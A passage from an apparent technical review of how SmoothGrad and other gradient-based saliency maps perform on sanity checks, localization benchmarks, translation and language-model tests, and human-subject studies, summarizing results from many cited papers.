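If speckle gives some methods an advantage, one remedy is to remove it from every map before comparing them. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea, which first appeared in the workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). The smoothed test computes each method's map on 50 noisy copies of the image, averages the maps and then measures SSIM. It also randomizes the layers from the input upwards, so that no trained layers remain below random ones.

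The repair in effect applies SmoothGrad to every method. Testing the raw gradient with smoothing is therefore the same as testing SmoothGrad without the repair, so it shows directly how averaging affects the score. On ImageNet photographs, with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, averaging made the gradient-based maps considerably more similar before and after randomization. It barely affected Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad's own score also got much worse, even though its maps already averaged 20 noisy copies, which suggests that they still contained a good deal of speckle.

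The ranking changed less than one might expect. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so roughly nine tenths of the gap remained. Either speckle explains only a small part of the differences between methods, or averaging 50 copies doesn't remove enough of it.

Hedström and colleagues also propose a test without any similarity measure. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. Writing H for the entropy,

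test score = (H after full randomization − H before) / H before

The test is based on the idea that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so the map should become more complex when the network is randomized. It changes the ranking of the methods considerably, placing Guided Backpropagation above both the raw gradient and SmoothGrad. No method did best on every dataset and network. In some settings, SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers.

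That result is weak evidence against SmoothGrad, because a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. A map whose highlights all moved to the other side of the image would keep the same entropy and score zero. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the three versions of the test are, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaged over their 16 comparisons, the original test scored 0.61, the smoothed test 0.62 and the entropy test 0.65. The maps from all the saliency methods, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree when the weights did, so all the methods pass the basic test of sensitivity.

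### The task and the base method

A trained network and a random one may also have similar maps because the image contains only one thing to mark. In an MNIST picture, that is the digit, which a trained network should respond to and a random one may too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this makes the test's outcome depend on the task as well as on the saliency method.

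They built tasks in which the two networks ought to have different maps. In one, each image contained two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the espresso's group of classes and ignore the other. The raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso after training, but highlighted both photographs when the weights were random.

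This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the weights. But the evidence is mostly example pictures, and anyone working with ordinary photographs still has reason to worry about a method whose maps of them barely change when the weights do. Yona and Greenfeld did not test noise averaging. They conclude more broadly that, on a suitable task, the test may be so easy that it can't distinguish between existing methods.

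For Integrated Gradients, the image can keep the map from changing. The method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, which doesn't depend on the network. On an MNIST digit with a black baseline, this difference is zero everywhere in the background, so the digit's shape appears in the map whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same pattern in Integrated Gradients maps as they randomized the layers of Inception v3. The absolute rank correlation stayed high, while the signed one fell to zero almost at once.

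*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compares test results with and without this multiplication. On Inception, leaving it out roughly halved the SSIM between the original and randomized maps, and the maps looked random from the third randomized layer onwards. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was also sensitive to the weights without the multiplication. In the label test on MNIST, the digit stayed visible in the multiplied maps, with or without SmoothGrad, but nearly vanished from the unmultiplied ones.

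Averaging therefore doesn't cause or fix this apparent failure, because every noisy copy still contains the digit, and so does the average. The experiments are small, with ten random draws per layer and at most ten images, but the explanation follows directly from the formula. It doesn't apply to every kind of input. In a language model that judged film reviews, both versions of Integrated Gradients changed a great deal, because the method adds up positive and negative scores over the many numbers that represent each word.

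### An ordinary network and a robust one

Random networks are unlike the ones people use, so comparing trained networks may be more informative. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared ordinary image classifiers with versions trained to resist adversarial changes to the input. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. The raw gradient maps of the robust networks showed outlines of objects, while those of the ordinary networks were full of speckle.

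Bansal and colleagues then applied SmoothGrad to the ordinary networks and compared the results with the raw gradient maps of the robust ones. The maps became more similar as the number of noisy copies averaged increased. SmoothGrad raised the average SSIM by a factor of up to about 1.4, and Guided Backpropagation raised it from 0.239 to 0.377, a factor of nearly 1.6. They summarize the effect of the denoising methods as an increase of about 1.5 times, and warn that it could mislead people about how different the networks are.

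The warning is justified for anyone who wants to know whether a network is robust. The speckle reflects a real difference, since the ordinary network's output reacts erratically to tiny changes in the input and the robust network's does not. SmoothGrad removes much of the speckle, which makes that difference harder to see.

It is less clear that the greater similarity is false. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a blurred model, and blurring an ordinary network makes it respond more steadily, as robust training also does. The two networks may also rely on some of the same parts of an object, which speckle had hidden. But SSIM rises whenever speckle disappears, so it could increase by a factor of 1.4 even if the maps were no more alike in which regions they marked as important. Bansal and colleagues smoothed only the ordinary network's maps in this comparison. A user would normally apply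 the same method to both networks, and might then see differences that this experiment could not reveal.

### The same network trained again

Networks with the same design, training set and nearly the same accuracy can still differ, because training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained each of several networks 30 times and compared the resulting maps for the same images. On Imagenette, the 30 ResNet18 networks had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

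They computed a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the overall size of the networks' average map by the overall size of the variation around it. A ratio above 1 means that what the maps have in common outweighs the variation. If the maps were unrelated noise centred on zero, the ratio for 30 networks would be about 0.18. SmoothGrad used Integrated Gradients as its base method.

| Dataset and network | Raw gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad |
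|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.436 | 0.612 | 0.627 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.555 | 0.742 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 0.435 | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Imagenette, VGG19 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.724 |
| Imagenette, ResNet18 | 0.589 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| Imagenette, ResNet101 | 0.444 | 0.577 | 0.470 |

Every ratio here is below 1. Of all the methods tested, only Grad-CAM exceeded 1. A ratio of 0.68 corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the maps of two networks. SmoothGrad made Integrated Gradients somewhat more consistent on CIFAR-10 but not on Imagenette. This comparison is rough because the SmoothGrad figures come from 50 images and the Integrated Gradients figures come from a tenth of the validation set.

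Ye and Farnia found a clearer benefit when they applied SmoothGrad to the raw gradient. It doubled the overlap between the most salient pixels of two networks trained on different images. Integrated Gradients already averages many gradients, so SmoothGrad may add less to it.

A smooth map can look reliable and still depend heavily on one training run. Averaging over noisy copies of an image reduces how much one network's map varies between nearby inputs, but it can't remove differences between networks. Woerl and colleagues reduced those differences by averaging the maps of many separately trained networks, which should raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5 for 30 networks.

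As with Ye and Farnia's results, whether the variation is a fault depends on whether the user wants to learn about the data or one particular network. Woerl and colleagues think the maps vary partly because the networks focus on different features, and don't conclude that the maps are wrong.

An experimenter could test whether the maps differ where the networks themselves differ by altering the input regions where two trained networks' maps disagree most, then checking whether the networks respond differently to the changes. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Woerl and colleagues made that comparison, so their results show how much the maps vary, but not how much they should vary given the differences between the networks.

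## Do the maps point at the right place?

A saliency map can depend on a network's weights and still mark the wrong part of the image. Localization scores measure how much of a map falls on the labeled object. SmoothGrad has raised these scores on photographs but lowered them on X-rays of pneumonia, and just blurring a map can also raise them. SmoothGrad's results are mixed in tests where experimenters plant features whose importance they control. Its clearest gains come from machine translation, where the inputs are words rather than images.

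### Ways to score a location

The pointing game counts a hit if the single highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Always pointing at the centre of the image already does well. Overlap scores use the whole object. The experimenter keeps the pixels above some threshold and compares them with the object's outline:

intersection over union = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

If a network recognises cars by their wheels, and the wheels cover a tenth of the car, a perfect map of the wheels scores only 0.1 on a measure that requires the map to fill the car's outline. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) proposes two measures without this requirement. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the outline, which is 1 for the map of the wheels. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring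 pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels in the object.

All these scores rest on the assumption that the network uses the object. Suppose a network has learned to recognise cows by the pasture around them. A faithful map of a cow photograph marks the grass and gets a mass accuracy of 0, while an edge detector that outlines the cow scores well. This case is realistic. Arras and colleagues cite earlier findings that image classifiers miss a cow on a beach and report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. On ordinary photographs, a high localization score therefore shows that a map is plausible, but it shows faithfulness only if the network relies on the object.

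SmoothGrad's localization gain on pasted digits in the *NoiseGrad* experiments is better evidence of faithfulness than its gain on ImageNet photographs, because the network may use the background in the photographs.

### Several photographs in one grid

The grid test needs no outlines. The experimenter tiles photographs of different classes into one image, computes the map for one of the classes and divides:

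grid score = positive scores in that class's tile / positive scores in the whole grid

A map that spreads its weight evenly over a four-tile grid scores 0.25. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele built such grids from ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so each tile should contain evidence for its own class and little for the others.

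That assumption can fail. One of their grids contains two different dogs, and covering parts of the second dog changed the score for the first dog's class. A faithful map would have to mark both dogs, and would score lower for doing so.

Their stricter version, DiFull, processes each tile separately with its own classifier. The other tiles cannot affect that classifier's output, so any weight on them is wrong. The raw gradient is almost perfect on this test because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. It is also zero on every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad cannot put weight on those pixels either. DiFull therefore can't distinguish the raw gradient from its averaged versions, and it doesn't test which pixels matter within the correct tile.

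On the ordinary grid, maps made from input gradients scored close to chance. Rao and colleagues suggest blurring the finished map, partly because SmoothGrad needs many passes through the network. On VGG11, wider blurs gave higher grid scores for both Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. Integrated Gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM with a filter 257 pixels wide on an image 448 pixels wide.

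A made-up example shows how a blur can achieve this. Suppose the scores average 0.1 in the correct tile and 0 in the other three, with independent speckle of standard deviation 1 everywhere. About half the scores in every tile are positive, so the map's grid score is only 0.27. Averaging each pixel over a 20 by 20 square reduces the speckle's standard deviation to 0.05 and raises the grid score to 0.63. The blur uses no new information from the network, because the faint difference between the tiles was already in the map. The grid score rises because positive and negative speckle cancel, so blurring after dropping the negative scores would leave it near 0.27.

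The results on other networks fit this explanation. Blurring did not systematically help gradient × input on ResNet18, or on a VGG11 with batch normalization, which recentres the values passed between layers around zero. Rao and colleagues argue that this recentring makes the sign of a pixel's contribution close to random. If so, blurring has no consistent difference to reveal. Signed SmoothGrad also lets positive and negative scores cancel, so its grid score should be compared with that of a single blurred map.

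### Chest X-rays

Doctors and researchers use saliency maps to find abnormalities in medical images, so localization matters in itself. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect collapsed lungs and pneumonia, then compared eight kinds of saliency map with regions marked on the X-rays. As a baseline, they averaged the marked regions from all the training and validation images and used the result as the map for every patient.

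The table shows the chance that a random pixel inside the marked region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so random scores would give 0.5. The original table labels the second row "SD", apparently a typo for SmoothGrad's abbreviation.

| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | 0.624 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.669 | 0.787 |
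| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.640 | 0.608 |
| Average marked region | 0.730 | 0.886 |

SmoothGrad made no difference to the raw gradient on collapsed lungs and made it much worse on pneumonia. It lowered the score of Integrated Gradients on both. None of the four maps beat the average region, which ignores the patient's X-ray. On the main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad came last of the eight methods on both datasets, with 0.024 for collapsed lungs and 0.160 for pneumonia. The average region scored 0.142 and 0.465.

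The added noise may explain these results. Pneumonia often appears as a faint haze, which noise could hide from the network, but testing this would require several noise levels. A lack of smoothness can't explain the results, because Arun and colleagues say their version of SmoothGrad also applies a Gaussian blur to the maps.

They also computed the maps for networks with random weights. On collapsed lungs, SmoothGrad maps from trained and random networks located the abnormality about equally well, with or without Integrated Gradients as the base method. On pneumonia, the random network's maps located it better. That network was never trained to detect pneumonia, so its maps' score must come from the structure of the X-ray. Raw gradient maps, by contrast, located both conditions better with trained weights.

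Even so, a faithful map can score low. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, and much of the tube may lie outside the marked region. If the network has learned to use the tube as a cue, a faithful map will highlight it and score lower. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend training a network specifically to find abnormalities if that is the goal.

### Changing how much a feature matters

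Experimenters can avoid the chest-tube problem by building the images themselves. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of simple shapes on a plain grey surface, paired with questions such as "What material is the small cyan sphere made of?" The correct answer depends on one known object, and the background is uninformative. But an uninformative region can still influence a network, as Kim and colleagues found with their patch of random values, so a map that highlights the background is not always wrong.

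Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compare two networks instead. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, then trained one network to name the object and the other to name the scene. Without the pasted objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. The objects clearly matter more to the object network, though nobody knows exactly how much they matter to either.

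They used three measures:

- Model contrast is the average score on the object in the object network's map minus the average in the scene network's map.
- Input dependence is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object a lower score than the scenery it covers.
- Input independence is the share of images in which a region's average score changes by less than 10% when the experimenter adds a dog-like patch designed to leave the network's output almost unchanged.

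SmoothGrad improved on the raw gradient's model contrast, and only Grad-CAM and a method based on whole concepts scored higher. On input dependence, however, the raw gradient and Grad-CAM did better than the other methods, including SmoothGrad. On input independence, most methods gave the dog-like patch a much higher score in over 80% of images, but the raw gradient and Grad-CAM did not.

Speckle could explain part of this pattern. Suppose speckle contributes 10 units to a region's average score and real sensitivity contributes 1. If the patch doubles the real sensitivity, the average rises from 11 to 12, or 9%, and the map passes the input-independence test. If averaging first cuts the speckle to 1 unit, the same change raises the average from 2 to 3, or 50%, and the map fails. Less speckle also makes real differences between networks easier to see, so reducing it could help SmoothGrad on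 model contrast and hurt it on input independence. Blurring the signed map before dropping its negative scores should have similar effects.

The input-dependence result is harder to dismiss, because pure speckle would score about 50% and the raw gradient did much better. Still, SmoothGrad's extra weight on the objects may not be a mistake. Removing the object made the scene network more confident in 86.7% of the images it classified correctly, so the object did affect the output, by counting against the correct class. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, but in photographs a positive gradient does not reliably show that a pixel supports the class.

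They also trained scene classifiers on images with dogs pasted into between one and all ten of the scene classes. The dog becomes a less useful clue as more classes contain it, and is useless when all ten do, so the maps' scores on it should fall. Grad-CAM's scores fell roughly in step with the dog's effect on accuracy, but those of the other maps, including SmoothGrad's, changed much less.

### Artifacts that a network has to use

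Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network does not necessarily use a clue just because it is useful. For example, it can ignore the dog and classify the scene from the scenery alone. Their own test rules this out by making the planted clue the only useful one.

Researchers took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin toss, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered only the images with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring the edges of the picture. A network that doesn't use the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most 50% on these images, so one that reaches 95% must depend on it. A saliency map's score is the share of its total absolute weight that falls inside the region the alterations can affect. The score uses this region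 for unaltered images too, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks using five kinds of image alteration, and 70 of the networks passed 95% accuracy. Their SmoothGrad maps averaged over 50 copies with 15% noise. None of the five methods tested, including SmoothGrad, consistently put nearly all its weight in the right region. Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, did best, with an average of 69% of its weight there when the region covered 40% of the image. SmoothGrad did not reliably give more weight to more visible alterations, and its weight on the right region did not clearly increase as the network became more accurate during training.

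The standard of nearly 100% may be too strict for gradient methods. A network can classify 95% of images correctly while its class score still shifts a little in response to pixels outside the region, and a gradient map is supposed to show those shifts. Because the share uses absolute values, leftover speckle outside the region also lowers it. Blurring the signed map before taking absolute values would probably raise the share by removing some of that speckle. Still, someone looking for a hidden watermark needs a map that makes it stand out, and SmoothGrad did not do this reliably.

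SmoothGrad appears to succeed on photographs with captions that name the class. A network trained with captions that are always right should rely on them. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, SmoothGrad's example map highlights the word "cab" more strongly than the other maps do. The textbook adds that nobody measured this, and that the other gradient maps might look just as good if their scores were rescaled.

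### Matching words in a translation

In text, the features are words, so smoothing cannot turn scattered highlighted points into a solid object. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) used saliency to find which source word a translation network relied on for each word it produced. They compared the resulting word pairs with annotators' reference pairs using the alignment error rate, which is 0 if a method finds every pair the annotators were sure of and adds none they ruled out.

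A translation network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. Ding and colleagues multiplied each number by the corresponding derivative and added up the products, keeping their signs. They also tested an older formula that averages the absolute derivatives. For SmoothGrad, they added noise to the embeddings and averaged the results over 30 noisy copies. As a control, they averaged the network's attention weights in the same way. The network uses these weights to combine information from the source words, and they are a common but unreliable guide to alignment.

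The table gives error rates, in percent, for Romanian to English when the networks had to produce the human translation. Each cell shows the error before and after noise averaging.

| Network | Attention weights | Absolute gradient | Signed gradient × embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 40.9 → 41.5 | 41.9 → 43.5 | 37.1 → 32.4 |
| LSTM | 47.1 → 50.7 | 44.5 → 45.7 | 54.2 → 40.4 |
| Transformer | 51.6 → 57.5 | 46.7 → 41.3 | 74.6 → 41.2 |

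With the signed formula, SmoothGrad lowered the error in all 36 of Ding and colleagues' comparisons, which covered six translation directions on three networks, each with the human translation and with the network's own. The gain was largest for the Transformer, whose single-gradient results were very poor. Its error from German to English fell from 77.7% to 36.4%. However, Ding and colleagues had chosen the noise settings using 30 of those test sentences.

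The absolute formula benefited less reliably from SmoothGrad, which improved it in all 12 comparisons for the Transformer, 8 of 12 for the LSTM and 2 of 12 for the convolutional network. Averaging the attention weights usually raised the error, so noise averaging does not improve every kind of score.

Averaging also spread the Transformer's scores more evenly over the source words. For German to English with the human translation, their entropy rose from 1.91 to 2.76. SmoothGrad thus put the right word first more often while making the map as a whole less sharply focused. Blurring the scores across neighbouring words would be unlikely to improve the ranking in this way, since it would mix the correct word's score with those of its neighbours.

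Agreement with human word pairs still measures plausibility. In the French sentence "Marie a vendu son vélo" (Marie sold her bicycle), an annotator would pair "son" with "her". But "son" can mean "his" or "her", so the network needs "Marie" to choose the right translation, and a faithful map might rank "Marie" first. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment to benchmark saliency methods, because the correct pairing is often ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks such as subject-verb agreement.

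### Number and gender in language models

Ding and Koehn (2021) took up that suggestion in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*. After "the consultant that loves the parents", for example, the next verb should be singular because "consultant" is singular. They replaced each language model's final layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, or masculine or feminine, so that the map explains only that choice. A map passes if the highest-scoring noun matches the prediction. If the model wrongly predicts a plural verb in the example, "parents" should score higher than "consultant".

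They measured consistency separately, as a stand-in for faithfulness. One test swaps nouns, such as "nun" for "woman", without changing the grammar, and correlates the word scores before and after. The other correlates the scores with those from a smaller model trained to imitate the original. The table shows results for template sentences in which the model predicted the correct grammatical number or, for gender, a feminine pronoun. Each cell shows the raw gradient's result, then SmoothGrad's. Both methods multiply the gradient by the embedding.

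| Model and task | Share of maps that pass | Consistency after swapping nouns | Consistency with smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, number | 0.371 → 0.951 | 0.532 → 0.481 | 0.370 → 0.453 |
| LSTM, gender | 0.440 → 0.981 | 0.447 → 0.560 | 0.082 → 0.071 |
| QRNN, number | 0.536 → 0.692 | 0.226 → 0.166 | 0.228 → 0.144 |
| QRNN, gender | 0.269 → 0.801 | 0.566 → 0.184 | 0.212 → 0.063 |
| Transformer, number | 0.785 → 0.879 | 0.367 → 0.604 | 0.219 → 0.598 |
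| Transformer, gender | 0.799 → 1.000 | 0.545 → 0.775 | 0.104 → 0.656 |

SmoothGrad made the maps more plausible in every row, and in 11 of 12 comparisons when all predictions and two further datasets of natural text are counted. The exception was the QRNN, a faster relative of the LSTM, whose pass rate on gender in natural text fell from 0.669 to 0.503.

These gains involve more than removing speckle. Random scores would pass half the time because there are only two nouns to choose from, but the raw gradient for the QRNN on gender passed only 27% of the time. It systematically scored the wrong noun higher, and averaging over nearby inputs reversed that tendency.

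SmoothGrad improved consistency throughout for the Transformer, gave mixed results for the LSTM and lowered consistency in every comparison for the QRNN. On gender, it roughly tripled the QRNN's pass rate but cut its consistency after a noun swap by two thirds. Ding and Koehn conclude that a more plausible map is not necessarily more faithful. However, consistency is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because a method that always gave the first noun the top score would be perfectly consistent. The smaller model may also reach its predictions differently from the model it imitates.

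The results also depend on details of the model. The smaller QRNN had only one layer fewer than the original, but its saliency maps were much more plausible and more consistent. Ding and Koehn therefore recommend testing a saliency method on the exact model it will be used to explain.

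## What people see in the maps and what they can do with them

Experiments with people measure which saliency map viewers prefer, what they believe about the network after seeing one, and whether it helps them do a task, such as predicting the network's next answer. Preferences reflect visual clarity and plausibility. Of these measures, only task performance bears on faithfulness, and only indirectly, because people can misread a faithful map. The few of these experiments that compare SmoothGrad with raw gradient maps mostly find little difference. The main exception is a task in which SmoothGrad seems to have helped people notice that a network was relying on the background.

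### Do people find averaged maps clearer?

Claims about how people see SmoothGrad maps rest largely on Smilkov and colleagues' own inspection of 200 images in their 2017 paper. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023), for example, describes its computed scores for SmoothGrad as consistent with human intuition, but it cites the 2017 paper for that intuition.

Few preference studies include noise averaging. In *NormLime* (2019), 83 crowd workers with graduate degrees compared four maps of the same handwritten digit and chose the one that best highlighted its distinctive pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared won 132 of the 1,660 votes (8%) and VarGrad won 151 (9%), while random choices would have given each about 25%. LIME won 438 votes and the paper's own method won 939. The comparison put the noise-averaged maps at a disadvantage, because each one had to summarise a whole class. The experimenters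 made them by averaging the maps of ten different images, which neither method is designed for. The workers also had no raw gradient map to choose, so the votes don't show whether noise averaging helped.

*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) did include the raw gradient. Its surveys each drew about 20 to 25 responses from people who knew machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. In one survey, respondents judged whether the maps justified a network's mistake. In another, they judged whether maps of several birds of one species highlighted the same parts. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

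| Map | Justifies the mistake | Focuses on the same parts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 3.26 | 3.79 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.18 | 3.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.11 | 3.82 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 3.19 | 3.71 |

Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, so these differences are negligible. Neither question was about which map looked cleaner, so SmoothGrad's maps may still look cleaner, but if they do, that didn't affect these two judgements.

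Some indirect evidence suggests that people would find SmoothGrad maps more orderly. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, split each map into changes that would leave the image looking natural and changes that would not. SmoothGrad increased the natural-looking share on most of their datasets. In a separate test, they asked people which of two maps of the same digit was more structured. People chose the map with the larger natural-looking share 315 times and the other 143 times. But Bordt and colleagues point out that a random pattern of natural-looking changes also appears structured, even though it has nothing to do with the network.

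Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, used a guessing game instead of asking for opinions. About 3,200 crowd workers saw the 5% of an image's pixels that a saliency map ranked highest and tried to name the food or animal. If they couldn't, they were shown more pixels. Grad-CAM's pixels worked best, while SmoothGrad and the raw gradient ranked in a different order on food photographs than on animal photographs. The game measures plausibility more objectively than opinions do, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. Lu and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises aeroplanes by the sky. A faithful map for that network would highlight the sky, which would not help workers name the aeroplane.

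When people rank saliency maps by helpfulness, they may be judging how clear the maps look. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four maps from most to least helpful and favoured the paper's own method. In later discussions, they said they liked its clear and crisp presentation.

### Confident but no better than chance

A saliency map can change what people believe about a network. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants described the features they thought a network was sensitive to. When they saw saliency maps, 84% of the features they mentioned were ones a map could highlight, such as fur patterns. This share was significantly larger than without maps. The maps changed what participants paid attention to, but their new beliefs were not necessarily correct.

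*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested such beliefs against a known answer. The experimenters trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on the image. For some networks the caption always matched the photograph, and for others it was random. The experimenters then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see which clue they relied on. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption, even when the caption had always been right during training.

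That result also casts doubt on the apparent success with captioned photographs in the previous section. A network trained with perfectly reliable captions need not rely on them, so a SmoothGrad map that strongly highlights the word "cab" may be marking the less important clue.

Fifty crowd workers then looked at SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps from two of the networks. They rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network, and how confident they felt. They correctly identified which was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led to the correct answer, the other did not.

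This experiment shows that confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. It does not show that noise averaging raises confidence, because the workers did not see raw gradient maps and the 52% combines both kinds of map.

The maps may also have been more accurate than the workers' answers. Suppose a caption covers 5% of an image and its pixels have an average score of 4, while the picture fills the rest and averages 1. The caption looks four times as bright but holds only about 17% of the total score. A viewer who judges by brightness would choose the caption, and one who judges by the total would choose the picture. The workers had no rule for turning a map into an answer, and ordinary users usually don't have one either.

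Trust ratings raise a similar problem, because higher trust is an improvement only if people trust correct classifications more than wrong ones. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience whether each map gave enough information to understand the network's decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. The maps were raw gradients from three networks trained in different ways, so the experiment doesn't test noise averaging.

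Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, reviews LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP and concludes that relying on them may be worse than not using them. One reason is that people tend to believe an algorithm even when its explanation is wrong or random. The evidence for this comes from other researchers' experiments and is not specific to SmoothGrad. It would apply to SmoothGrad if cleaner maps were also more persuasive, but that is untested.

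### Spotting a defective network

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Most had some experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs, the network's predictions and one of three kinds of map, then rated how ready the network was to sell, from 1 to 5. One defective network had learned to use the background, because every training photograph of a breed had the same scene behind the dog, such as a canyon for all the beagles. The table gives average ratings.

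| Map | Normal network | Network that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People's ratings of the normal and defective networks differed by 1.79 points with SmoothGrad and 1.53 with the raw gradient, but the two methods' ratings did not differ significantly for either network. They also did not differ significantly in the three other defective conditions, including a network trained on random labels. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the defective network slightly higher than the normal one.

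Participants said they relied mainly on the predicted labels. For the normal network, 40% of those with SmoothGrad maps and 30% of those with raw gradient maps gave another reason, which was that the map highlighted the part of the image they expected. These participants were judging the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

Everyone in this experiment saw a map, so it can't show whether having a map is better than having none. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included a group that saw no explanation. They recruited 200 people, ranging from novices to machine-learning researchers. SmoothGrad was the only saliency method they showed. Another group saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes. The experimenters warned some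 participants that the network might rely on a spurious signal, a clue that matches the label in the training images but has no real connection to it. The table gives median ratings, where 5 means the participant would definitely recommend the network.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Defective, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
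| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because participants never clearly rejected the defective network. With a warning, only TCAV led them to reject it.

SmoothGrad's results are a little better than that verdict suggests. Among people who were given no warning, its maps made them less willing to recommend the defective network, though not enough to reject it. The maps lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, a drop the paper marks as statistically significant. The drop was the same size among people who were warned, but it was not significant.

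The experiment can't show whether raw gradient maps would have done as well, but a computed comparison in the same paper suggests they might have. The researchers trained networks to rely on a tag added to the images, then used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. Raw gradient maps scored 0.65 on hand X-rays, 0.51 on knee X-rays and 0.71 on dogs. SmoothGrad scored 0.66, 0.49 and 0.76. When the spurious signal was a blurred background, neither method scored above 0.30.

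Both methods also raised false alarms. Even when a network did not rely on the tag, its maps of tagged images resembled the ideal map for a network that did, with scores of 0.42 to 0.76 for the raw gradient and 0.48 to 0.73 for SmoothGrad. A tester who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a sound network.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown spurious signals, and proposes a common measure for comparing different types of explanation. Both papers could be right, because a calculation can detect a consistent difference between two sets of maps that a person looking at a few images would miss.

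### Predicting the network's next answer

The best way to test whether someone has learned how a network works is to have them predict its output on new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran this test with 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions and maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They repeated this three times. The new images came without maps, because a map can reveal the network's answer without helping people understand how the network works. Each person saw only one kind of map, with about 30 people in each group.

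There were three tasks, each with two possible answers:

- A network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images, so people who just named the animal correctly would score about 50%.
- A network distinguished two plant families by their leaves, using details that people without training would not know.
- A standard ImageNet network confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of its answers were wrong.

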